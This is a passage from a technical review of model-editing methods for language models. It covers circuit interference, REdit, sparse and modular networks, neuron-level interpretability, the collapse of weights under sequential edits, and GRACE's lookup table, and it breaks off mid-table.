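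Proportionality between interference and circuit overlap is a much stronger claim than a negative correlation between interference and Jaccard distance. Two circuits with no edges in common have a Jaccard distance of 1, so proportionality requires zero interference at that distance, or α + β = 0. A negative slope can occur even with a lot of interference between separate circuits. It also doesn't establish the paper's weaker version of the law, that more overlap always means more interference.

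Using the absolute value also counts improvements as interference. If correcting the aneurysm inference raised accuracy on modus tollens from 60% to 70%, the interference would be the same as if accuracy had fallen to 50%. The unedited model answers only 45% to 61% of the questions correctly, depending on the level, so it has a lot of room to improve. An editor who finds that two rules have similar circuits therefore learns that editing one may affect the other, but not whether the effect will be harmful.

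The prediction is also the same whichever of the two rules is edited, because the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i. But within a single weight matrix, the interference with j from editing i can be quite different from the interference with i from editing j, as in the earlier example with three keys.

The correlation could also arise because patterns share answers. Every question has the answer TRUE, FALSE or N/A, and a few steps of training on a pattern whose answer is N/A could make the model more likely to say N/A to everything, which would change its accuracy on all the other patterns. Attribution is based on the probability of the right answer, so two patterns with the same answer may also appear to have similar circuits because they use the same final edges to produce it. Comparing only pairs of patterns with the same answer would help to rule this out.

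REdit provides some evidence beyond the correlation because it deliberately changes the circuits. Reshaping moved the circuits for different patterns farther apart, and those patterns interfered with each other less. It also moved the circuits for versions of the same pattern closer together, and those versions affected each other more. The law predicts both results, although the reshaping also trains the model in other ways.

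### Reshaping the circuits

REdit has four parts.

1. **Contrastive reshaping.** A circuit is a list of edges that are either in or out, which gradient descent can't adjust directly. REdit therefore works with the vector w of attribution scores for all the edges, scaled to length 1. For each pattern it takes a second vector w⁺ from other versions of the same pattern, and vectors w⁻ from different patterns. It then trains the model to reduce

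   −log [ exp(w · w⁺) / (exp(w · w⁺) + Σ exp(w · w⁻)) ]

If w · w⁺ is 0.8 and two other patterns each have a product of 0.6 with w, the loss is 0.97. Lowering both of those products to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.69. Training therefore pulls versions of the same pattern together and pushes different patterns apart.

2. **Meta-learning.** To help the reshaping carry over to new patterns, REdit doesn't apply each training step directly. It starts from the current weights, takes five steps on one set of patterns, does the same from the same starting point on another set, and then moves the weights towards the average of the two results. Changes that suit both sets survive better than changes that suit only one.

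3. **Two protections.** One adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities change on questions that it already answers correctly. The other calculates the direction in which a step would most affect the loss on the current pattern, and removes half of the step's component along it. This is a softer relative of AlphaEdit's null-space projection, and protects one direction at a time.

4. **The edit.** After the reshaping, an ordinary LoRA edit trains on one question for ten steps.

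Anyone rebuilding the method from the paper should check two details against the released code. The paper gives a learning rate of one millionth for both the inner steps and the final move towards the average. Taken literally, the final move would keep only a millionth of an already tiny change, leaving the weights practically the same. The pseudocode also calculates the protected direction from the training objective instead of the loss on the pattern, so each step would be projected against its own direction, which would only halve it.

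The reshaping takes 200 steps of about a minute each on four A100 processors, or a little over three hours. A single ROME edit takes seconds, but someone with many inferences to correct could presumably reshape the model once and then make several edits.

### What reshaping adds to an edit

The next table gives the results for the easiest and hardest levels. Generality is accuracy on other versions of the edited pattern. Locality must mean the share of previously correct answers on other patterns that stay correct after the edit, because the unedited model gets too many wrong for plain accuracy to be above 90%.

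| Method | Easiest: generality | Easiest: locality | Hardest: generality | Hardest: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7% | – | 45.1% | – |
| LoRA | 63.8% | 84.9% | 50.1% | 92.3% |
| ROME | 67.8% | 89.8% | 51.5% | 94.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9% | 87.0% | 54.2% | 92.2% |
| REdit | 74.1% | 94.3% | 55.0% | 94.4% |

On the easiest level, reshaping improves both generality and locality, whereas raising the learning rate of a plain edit improves generality but reduces locality. LoRA alone adds only 3.1 points to the unedited model's accuracy on the pattern, while REdit adds 13.4. Reshaping also reduces the share of correct answers lost on other patterns from about 15% to 6%, which is still a lot for an edit made with one question.

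On the hardest level, REdit leads AlphaEdit by 0.8 points on generality, which is within the variation between runs. ROME matches REdit's locality there, but partly because its edits are weak, since it succeeded on the edited question itself much less often than the other methods. All the methods leave the model wrong on at least 45% of the other cases of the rule it was supposed to learn.

Some of REdit's gain in generality comes before the edit. Lei and colleagues found that reshaping alone made the model slightly more accurate at every difficulty level, with the largest gain on the easiest. They suggest that reshaping suppresses noisy connections. Reshaping also uses the correct answers to many questions, which LoRA, ROME and AlphaEdit don't use, and this may contribute to the gain. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same questions without the contrastive objective,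 so it can't separate the benefit of distinct circuits from that of extra training.

The ablation shows that the protections matter. Without the projection, locality on the easiest level falls from 94.3% to 89.5%, and generality on the hardest level falls from 55.0% to 50.9%, almost to LoRA's score. Removing the penalty on changed outputs has a similar effect, and removing the meta-learning has a smaller one.

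Lei and colleagues also reshaped the model on 20% to 80% of the patterns and edited the rest. Generality and locality fell slightly as the share decreased, but stayed higher than without reshaping. This is encouraging for an editor who doesn't know in advance which inference will need correcting. However, on the easiest level, 20% of the patterns is only one or two, and all the unseen patterns belong to the same small family of logic puzzles.

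They tested other kinds of reasoning with 600 school mathematics problems from TemplateGSM. All the methods did worse than on logic, and REdit did best. A "pattern" in this test is a word problem with slots for names, places and numbers, such as one about items sold in April and May, so high generality means solving the same story with different details. The aneurysm correction requires a harder kind of transfer, because it has to apply to a case about a pump with an alarm. On questions about dates, REdit raised generality from 41.5% to 57.6%, compared with 50.8% for AlphaEdit, and its locality of 90.7% was close to ROME's 91.2%.

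The method also worked on a second model, Gemma-3-1B. On the easiest level, it reached 70.8% generality and 80.6% locality, compared with 64.8% and 76.3% for LoRA. Both models are small. These results also test the editing method more than the law, which Lei and colleagues examined in Qwen.

### A search for the place where skills interfere

If interference comes from shared parts of a circuit, we should be able to find those parts and stop the interference there. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tried something similar with skills taught separately to the same model. Each skill was a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned input vectors, and the model's own weights never changed. For example, one skill shifted a string of digits to the left, and another swapped neighbouring digits.

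The skills worked well alone, but when the researchers put two blocks in one prompt for the model to apply both operations in order, average accuracy was at most 7.6% in every model. When they used two separate calls, with the second starting from the written output of the first, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

They looked for an internal cause of the failure in several ways. Copying a working internal state into a failing run raised accuracy by at least ten points in 19 of 30 cases. But with one fixed location for each model and a looser measure based on the first digit, the copied state beat all the controls in only 7 of 39 cases. Blocking early access to the second skill's block restored the first skill in none of 22 cases, and a few attention heads didn't explain the failure either. In the largest model, a wider search for bands of layers that would restore the combination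 succeeded in one of five cases, short of the three they required.

None of the interventions revealed a local mechanism sufficient to explain the interference. The cause might be spread across the network or lie somewhere the interventions didn't target, or the interventions might not have reproduced the natural process well enough.

This negative result doesn't contradict the Circuit-Interference Law, because it involved two skills that disrupted each other while both were active, whereas Lei and colleagues changed the weights for one pattern and then tested another on its own. It is a bigger problem for the idea that interference can be repaired at a single shared component. A circuit distance adds up small overlaps across thousands of edges, so it could predict interference reasonably well even if no single edge is responsible.

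Another result makes it harder to claim that each operation has a single circuit. The researchers trained skills next to particular partners until the combinations worked, with median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3% in two Qwen models. They then replaced each partner with a block trained separately to perform the same operation. Accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement scored at least 90% alone. Two blocks can therefore give the same answers but interact very differently with the rest of the computation. If the same is true of rules in a model's weights, an edit that preserves every answer on modus tollens questions might still break longer arguments that use modus tollens as one step.

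The researchers also repaired failing combinations by retraining one of the two blocks, which is closer to editing. After training on eight examples of the combined task alone, the retrained block's median accuracy on its original task fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%. Mixing in examples of the original task kept it between 88.9% and 99.0%, but doubled the number of examples. Training on new material alone had also destroyed earlier learning in the penguin experiment.

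### Building networks with more separate parts

REdit separates rules in a finished model. Developers could also train a network from the beginning so that it keeps different functions apart.

Brain-inspired modular training, which Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced in 2023, arranges neurons in an imaginary space and penalises long connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up close to each other. Lei and colleagues adapted it to language models and followed it with a LoRA edit. In Qwen, generality on the easiest level was 72.2%, almost as high as REdit's, but locality was only 61.5%, and on the hardest level it was 52.3%. They attribute the low locality to the method disrupting the model's existing mechanisms. Gemma showed no such damage on the hardest level, where locality was 87.6% against REdit's 87.3%. Both models had finished their original training before the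 modular training began, so these results are weak evidence about networks that are modular from the start.

Gradient routing gives developers more direct control by letting them choose which weights each training example may update. Everything the network learns from certain examples then goes into a chosen part of it. This suits a topic such as virology better than an inference pattern such as modus tollens. To route modus tollens into its own part, developers would have to find where the training text uses it, and those uses are mixed with everything else the text is about.

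Weight-sparse transformers don't need labels of this kind. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This left each neuron with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall performance. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

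Small circuits are less likely to overlap by chance, but they aren't necessarily separate. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Changing one of those nine might affect only this rule, but changing what a component responds to could also affect whatever uses the other 32.

A readable circuit can also show an editor why a model makes a mistake. Gao and colleagues found that one model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the earlier text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Someone correcting the rule would know that the averaging caused the error without having to infer it from examples.

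These models take a lot of compute to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They have also trained sparse models to mirror the computations of an existing dense model, but they call the results preliminary.

Even in a sparse model, most individual weights don't have one obvious function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to identify those places, such as those after a verb of speech. To pass, the program had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, leave little of the effect outside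 the places it identified, and meet both criteria on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Second sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. Sparsity helps, but an editor who picks a nonzero weight at random usually won't know everything that depends on it. The remaining weights don't all serve several rules, since many have effects too small to measure reliably. Even an accurate description may not correspond to a rule, because it only identifies the text in which the weight matters.

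### What clean neurons would mean for an editor

Several results from late 2026 suggest that ordinary models are less tangled than researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these units have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

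In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. In the cases they sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Even when a neuron's function is clear, editing it can affect more than one fact. In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Because these two unrelated facts depend on the same neuron, changing its output to correct one would probably damage the other.

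Rules can share neurons in the same way. Suppose a layer has four neurons, each with one job, and the layer's keys record which of them are active. The table compares two edits to the faulty aneurysm inference, a rank-one edit with C set to the identity matrix and an edit that changes only what the "or" neuron contributes.

| Case | Medicine | Machinery | Negation | "Or" | Moved by rank-one edit | Moved by "or" edit |
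|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty inference, aneurysm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty inference, pump | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Modus tollens, medical | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Neither bleeding nor swelling | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rank-one edit moves modus tollens exactly as far as the pump case, although no neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

Knowing what the neurons do still helps a great deal, because it points to the "or" edit, which corrects the pump case fully and leaves modus tollens alone. But that edit also breaks the valid inference from a scan with neither bleeding nor swelling, because that inference has the same key as the faulty one. To protect it, the editor would need a neuron that distinguishes ruling out one alternative from ruling out both. A real layer has thousands of neurons and may well contain such a neuron.

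The number of neurons involved is a further obstacle. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them have an understandable connection to the fact. An editor could therefore understand how the model recalls a fact and still have to change dozens of neurons, each of which might also be involved in recalling other facts.

Evidence on how many neurons a single prediction needs is mixed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 35 billion weights that sends each token to a few specialised blocks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

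The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These counts cover everything the model does for a token, including grammar, so one fact or rule presumably needs far fewer neurons. Even so, an editor of a larger model has more active neurons to search through and more places where two rules could overlap.

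An edit may also leave the old rule in place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. They also found that, in models other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A LoRA edit to the aneurysm inference might similarly keep the neurons behind the faulty conclusion and add a signal that suppresses them. The error could then return in any case that doesn't trigger that signal.

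## Making many edits in a row

Correcting one rule often takes more than one edit. If the aneurysm error comes back in questions about pumps, an editor will probably try to correct it again, and anyone who maintains a model for months will have other errors to fix. In sequential editing, each edit changes weights that earlier edits have already altered, so an edit that passes every test when made alone can still help ruin the model.

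Part of the reason is that interference adds up. Each edit slightly changes other stored values, so all the later edits disturb the earliest ones, as the formula for accumulated interference showed. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested how edits affect unrelated abilities by applying four editing methods to three models and measuring performance on eight tasks, including school mathematics, summarising and dialogue. As ROME edits accumulated, the scores fluctuated and drifted downwards. A single edit with KN, an older method that changes the neurons most strongly linked to a fact, brought LLaMA-1 7B close to zero on every task.

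In GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit changed 10% of the entries in the edited matrix by more than 17% of their original value. After 15 edits, 52% had changed that much. The sum of all the absolute changes grew about sevenfold. It would have grown 15-fold if every edit had made the same change, and roughly fourfold if the edits had been unrelated, so the edits seem to have partly reinforced each other.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of an edit's entries that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. With RECT, ROME and MEMIT kept over 94% of their efficacy and generality over rewordings, and locality improved. The models also kept more of their general abilities on most tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues did not establish whether RECT would work for longer series of edits.

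### How the weights grow

Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, recorded the Frobenius norm, or overall size, of an edited matrix in Llama 2 7B:

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.05 | 116.57 |
| 1 | 117.12 | 116.59 |
| 10 | 118.28 | 116.91 |
| 50 | 142.63 | 118.26 |
| 100 | 269.49 | 121.68 |
| 500 | – | 6,307.3 |
| 1,000 | – | 9,291.1 |

The norm had risen by 4% after 100 MEMIT edits and was 54 times its original size after 500. Edits of constant size can't add up to such a jump, so the later edits must have been far larger than the early ones.

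The rank-one edit shows how this can happen. With C set to the identity matrix, the edit removes the part of W that acts on the key k and puts a new part in its place, at right angles to everything that remains. The squared norm therefore changes by a simple amount:

new ‖W‖² = old ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

Here v_old is the value that the current matrix returns for k, and v_new is its replacement. The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. This is probably common, because the optimiser finds the new value by adding a vector to the current one. A larger matrix tends to return longer values, and the next edit starts from those. If each new value is longer than the old one by a fixed proportion, the growth is roughly exponential. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that the squared norm grew exponentially over a series of such edits.

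### Early signs of collapse

The norm of the whole matrix is a late warning sign because the original weights dominate it. The distance from the original weights, ‖W − W₀‖, is more sensitive. If the MEMIT edits in the table changed the weights roughly at right angles to the original matrix, this distance was about 9 after ten edits, or 8% of the original norm, while the norm itself had risen by only 0.3%. After 100 edits, the distance was about 35, or 30% of the original norm.

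Questions about neighbouring facts tend to show damage before general benchmarks do. In Li and Chu's tests on Llama 3 8B, locality, which these questions measure, fell from 88.7% to about 68% after 3,000 edits, even with the two best methods. After 5,000 edits, the same methods had lost only three or four points on MMLU, a general benchmark.

General ability can then fail quickly. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* tracked 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, made in 20 rounds of 100. Efficacy, generality and scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, were stable at first, fell rapidly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20.

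The same experiment tracked the directions in which the edited matrix has its strongest effects. One measure, the cosine between the strongest components of the original and edited matrices, dropped sharply only after about round 15. The model was already failing its tests by then, so this measure looks more useful for explaining a collapse than for preventing one. Individual directions rotated more gradually, so they may give an earlier warning. By the end, they were almost at right angles to their original positions.

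The paper's remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an edit that reads from or writes to the strongest directions. With this filter, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 83.5% after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions.

### Leakage from the null space

AlphaEdit's projection ought to stop old values from drifting at all. If a single edit leaves them unchanged, so should ten thousand. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, checked this by measuring what they call knowledge leakage:

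‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

Here W is the original matrix, Δ is the sum of all the edits so far, and K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values. With a perfect projection, the leakage would stay at zero. AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and was often higher than MEMIT's, which has no projection.

The cause is the threshold that AlphaEdit uses to find its null space. K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so its true null space contains only the zero vector, and every edit made in the approximate null space slightly changes the layer's outputs for the knowledge it is meant to preserve.

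The earlier bound on this disturbance also applies to a series of edits, with their total change in place of that of a single edit. Limiting leakage therefore depends on both the size of each edit and how the edits combine.

BetaEdit puts MEMIT's penalty on old keys back into AlphaEdit's objective to discourage leakage. It also adds the keys of past edits to the matrix used to find the null space. Recalculating the projector after every edit would take too long, so BetaEdit does it about once every 1,000 edits.

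### Taking past edits into account

A history-aware method penalises changes to the values of items it has already edited. This obviously helps to preserve those items, but Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why it also preserves general abilities. Their theorem compares two series of T edits, where T is greater than 1. If Aₜ is the change made at step t by a method that ignores past edits, and Bₜ is the corresponding history-aware change, then

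‖B₁ + B₂ + … + B_T‖ < ‖A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T‖

The penalty steers each new edit away from directions that earlier edits have used, so the changes reinforce each other less.

The theorem assumes that the edits don't conflict. More exactly, if we multiply any two of the changes entry by entry and add up the products, the sum must not be negative. A small example shows why this matters. Take two items with the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), use the identity matrix as the penalty for disturbing old knowledge, and suppose that each item needs a change of size 1. The table gives the norm of the total change after both edits:

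| How the second edit treats the first | Both items need the same change | The items need opposite changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| History-aware | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Matches a joint edit of both items | 0.69 | 0.64 |

When the items need opposite changes, the history-aware series changes the weights more, because its second edit cancels less of the first. Accounting for the first edit still helps, because the first item keeps 34% of its intended change instead of 20%.

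A long series of edits will probably include some pairs that break the assumption, since the interference coefficients measured in real models were both positive and negative. Rules that look alike but need different answers are especially likely to conflict. Correcting the aneurysm inference and then trying to strengthen modus tollens would probably involve two such rules.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether any method of making edits smaller would work just as well. They doubled MEMIT's penalty on old keys, replaced the past keys with random ones, and tried RECT. All three reduced the total change somewhat but made the edits less successful.

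They then compared methods on CounterFact, making one edit at a time. All the methods in the next table are history-aware, and an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's most probable one.

| Model | Method | Efficacy after 300 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
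| Qwen3-4B | MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

Scores after 300 edits give almost no indication of which methods will keep working. RECT, which doesn't account for past edits, was at zero on all three models by 5,000 edits. BetaEdit is the only method that still works on every model after 10,000 edits, but its lead isn't always large. On ZsRE, it scored 96.6% on Llama at that point, against 93.2% for history-aware MEMIT.

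BetaEdit also does a lot of damage that the efficacy scores don't measure. On Llama, the share of neighbouring CounterFact questions for which the model ranked the right answer first fell by more than half, from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits. The MMLU score fell only slightly, from 60.1 after 300 edits to 57.4, so a general test can miss serious damage near the edits.

On Llama, removing either of BetaEdit's additions, the leakage penalty or the projection for past edits, left efficacy at zero after 5,000 edits. On GPT-J, removing either one lowered efficacy by less than five points, even after 10,000 edits. Oddly, history-aware MEMIT, which has no projection, lasted through more edits than AlphaEdit on Llama. MEMIT's penalty on old keys may have been more useful than AlphaEdit's projector, which fits the earlier finding that the projector leaves most edits almost unchanged.

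A later paper, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), derives upper limits on how fast the weights can grow. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits when a method ignores past edits, but only with the logarithm of that number when the method is history-aware. A history-aware method divides each edit by a matrix that gains a term with every edit, so the hundredth edit is roughly a hundredth as large as the first. Relative to the first edit, the sizes add up to roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches only about 9.8 after 10,000 edits.

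These limits assume that the residuals, the changes in value that the edits have to make, stay below some fixed size. That assumption seems to have failed in the Llama 2 series, where the norm grew far faster than linearly with the number of edits.

The limit doesn't rise at all if every step gives the same weights as editing all the items together from the start. The paper derives an update that does this, which simplifies to

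Δ = λ₁(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

W is the current matrix, v is the target value computed from the original model, and λ₁ is the weight given to the new items. A combines the old keys with the keys of all the edits so far, including the new one. The term v − Wk is the change still needed after earlier edits. When both items in the example need the same change, the first edit moves the second item by 0.3, so the second edit needs to supply only the remaining 0.7. An editor has to store A but not every past key and value. Rounding errors can still build up over a long series.

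### Several edits to one subject

As in the earlier Apple example, facts about one subject have nearly identical keys, so protecting past edits can't keep those facts separate. This matters when an editor updates, for example, both a player's team and citizenship. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* tested MEMIT on GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject, keeping the total number of edits fixed. Efficacy and generality over rewordings fell as the number of edits per subject rose. Locality and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, hardly changed, so checking only those two would have missed the problem.

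They also compared series in which the first and last edits concerned the same subject with series in which they concerned different ones. With ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, the first edit did much worse when the subject was the same. Three other methods showed little difference, but they were less effective at editing in general. The problem is largely hidden in standard benchmarks, since CounterFact has an average of only 1.1 records per subject, compared with 4.9 in the benchmark built for this study.

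*MEMIT-Merge* points out that making the edits in one batch doesn't solve the problem. If the errors on two such edits count equally, the total error is smallest when the matrix returns the average of the two values, which may not produce either answer reliably. An editor could instead search for a single value that gives the right answer to both prompts.

This problem is likely to be common with rules. The formula, description and instances of the geometric mean all contain the same name, so separate edits to them would have similar keys if the editor reads the key from that name. An inference pattern has no name to use, so the obvious alternative is the last token of the prompt. But many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap heavily. In the BetaEdit experiments, history-aware editing of Llama with keys from the last token had an efficacy of only 54.7% after 300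 edits and 0% after 2,000, compared with 96.8% and 95.6% with keys from the subject. A series of edits to logical rules might therefore fail much sooner than the CounterFact results suggest.

### Sparse, protected and merged edits

AdaEdit is designed to reduce the overlap between edits by making each one sparser. It splits an edit into its strongest input and output directions, keeps only the largest entries of each direction, rescales each direction to its original length and rebuilds the edit from them. It also calculates the target from the feed-forward block's output instead of the whole hidden state, because Li and Chu found that this made the targets for different facts less similar.

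After 3,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, AdaEdit had 97.3% efficacy and 68.2% locality. AlphaEdit had 97.2% and 68.5%, so sparsity brought no clear advantage over the best existing method. AdaEdit did much better than RECT, which had 76.7% and 42.8%. After 5,000 edits, AdaEdit scored slightly higher than AlphaEdit on school mathematics (54.5% against 51.6%, down from 57.4% before editing) and slightly lower on a test of general knowledge.

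ManiEdit protects past edits more strictly. It uses a soft penalty for ordinary text, as MEMIT does, but projects each new edit away from the keys of all the earlier ones. Tests on passages of text, which need several keys each, measured how strongly all the later edits acted on an earlier edit's keys, relative to that edit's own effect. Over 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the median ratio was 8.72 without the projection and 0.297 with it, about 29 times lower.

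On Llama 3 8B, ManiEdit outscored MOSE, the strongest competing method, on how closely the model's answers matched the new text in meaning. ManiEdit scored 76.2 after 500 edits and 77.0 after 1,000, while MOSE fell from 62.4 to 54.7. Replacing ManiEdit's soft penalty on ordinary text with a null-space projection reduced its score after 500 edits to 8.2. This supports using a penalty to protect old knowledge and a projection to protect past edits, as BetaEdit also does.

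*ManiEdit* mostly preserved general abilities. On Qwen, the MMLU score fell from 70.4% to 64.9% after 500 edits, whereas RECT reduced it to 9.3% after only 100. These tests don't measure whether neighbouring facts stayed unchanged. *ManiEdit* also has limited capacity, because each independent key uses up one of the matrix's 18,944 input directions. The 500 passages had 1,427 keys, so at that rate edits could use up every direction after about 6,600 passages.

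The edits may also come from different places. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, consider organisations, such as hospitals, that want to combine their corrections in one model without sharing the original edit requests. Each organisation edits its own copy with AlphaEdit, and a server merges the changes. They divided 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties:

| How the edits reach the shared model | Efficacy | Locality |
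|---|---|---|
| One editor makes them all | 97.1% | 64.4% |
| Average of the ten changes | 31.2% | 77.2% |
| Sum of the ten changes | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| Merging rule designed for MEMIT | 79.7% | 60.2% |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7% | 66.4% |

Averaging shrinks each party's edit to a tenth of its size, which explains both the low efficacy and the high locality. The MEMIT rule weights each change by a matrix, which pushes part of the result out of AlphaEdit's null space, even though every party's own change lies inside it. FedAlphaEdit first undoes each party's scaling, then rescales the combined change using statistics from all the parties. This matches central editing almost exactly for a single layer, but a small gap remains with several layers because each party's edits to the lower layers alter the keys in the higher ones.

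Sugawara and Okada didn't test conflicting edits. If one hospital weakens an inference that another strengthens, no merging rule can determine which edit is right. The statistics can also reveal information about a party's edits, so keeping the requests local doesn't guarantee privacy.

### Batches, stopping points and fresh starts

If corrections can wait, a batch is usually safer than a series. In tests on Llama 3 8B, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* found that batch editing still worked with 10,000 edits, while sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed after about 2,000. However, Gu and colleagues found that general abilities usually declined as batches got larger. If a correction is urgent, an editor can apply it immediately with an update that matches batch editing, or make a temporary edit and replace it when the next batch is ready.

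Published results vary too much to give a safe number of edits. In one study, AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Its efficacy was 97.2% after 3,000 edits in Li and Chu's tests, but zero after 5,000 in the BetaEdit experiments. Li and Chu report that AdaEdit held up relatively well at 10,000 edits, yet its efficacy in the BetaEdit experiments was zero by 5,000. Differences in batch size and settings may explain some of this, but editors still have to find out how many edits their own model can take.

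A sensible routine is to test the model after every batch with questions about the oldest edits, the newest edits and the rules that need protection. For the aneurysm correction, that means repeating the modus tollens questions each time, even when the latest batch is unrelated to logic. The editor should also record the size of each new edit and the total distance from the original weights. History-aware edits should generally get smaller over the series. If they start to grow steadily, the editor should stop, even if the model still passes its tests.

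The next step is to go back to the original weights and apply all the edits as one batch. This is also worth doing when many edits have replaced earlier ones, or when several concern the same subject. The editor needs to keep the original weights and a list of every request, because the edited matrix alone doesn't show which changes belong to which edit. Before starting again, they can delete outdated requests and find joint targets for edits that share a key. They should also recalculate all the keys and targets from the original model, since the old ones may reflect damage from earlier edits.

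Starting afresh takes much less time than retraining. In the comparison with CrispEdit, 3,000 AlphaEdit edits took about six hours, so an editor could rebuild a model of that size overnight. If modus tollens still fails after a fresh batch, the order of the edits wasn't the main problem. The editor then has to look for individual edits that conflict with that rule, or make fewer changes to those weights.

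## Keeping the new rule outside the shared weights

An editing method can avoid gradually degrading the original network's weights by freezing them and storing corrections separately. For each query, a gate controls whether a stored correction is used. If none is used, the answer is exactly what it was before editing, however many edits the store holds.

The faulty rule also stays in the frozen weights, though. If the gate is too narrow, it misses some cases the new rule should cover, and the network still gives the old wrong answer. If the gate is too wide, it catches queries that the original network would have answered correctly. This method therefore avoids interference between weights but introduces errors in where the new rule applies. For the aneurysm correction, the gate has to open for the pump case and stay shut for modus tollens.

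### A lookup table of activations

GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Aging with GRACE*, attaches a table to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model made its mistake. The value is a vector that the editor trains, in 100 steps, until the model gives the right answer. For a new query, GRACE finds the key nearest to the query's hidden state. If the hidden state falls within that key's radius, the value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer works as usual.

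Suppose GRACE stores the aneurysm error under the four-neuron key from the earlier example, whose neurons stood for medicine, machinery, negation and "or". The table shows which cases would fall within different radii.

| Case | Distance from the key | Should the edit apply? | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.2 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty inference, aneurysm | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
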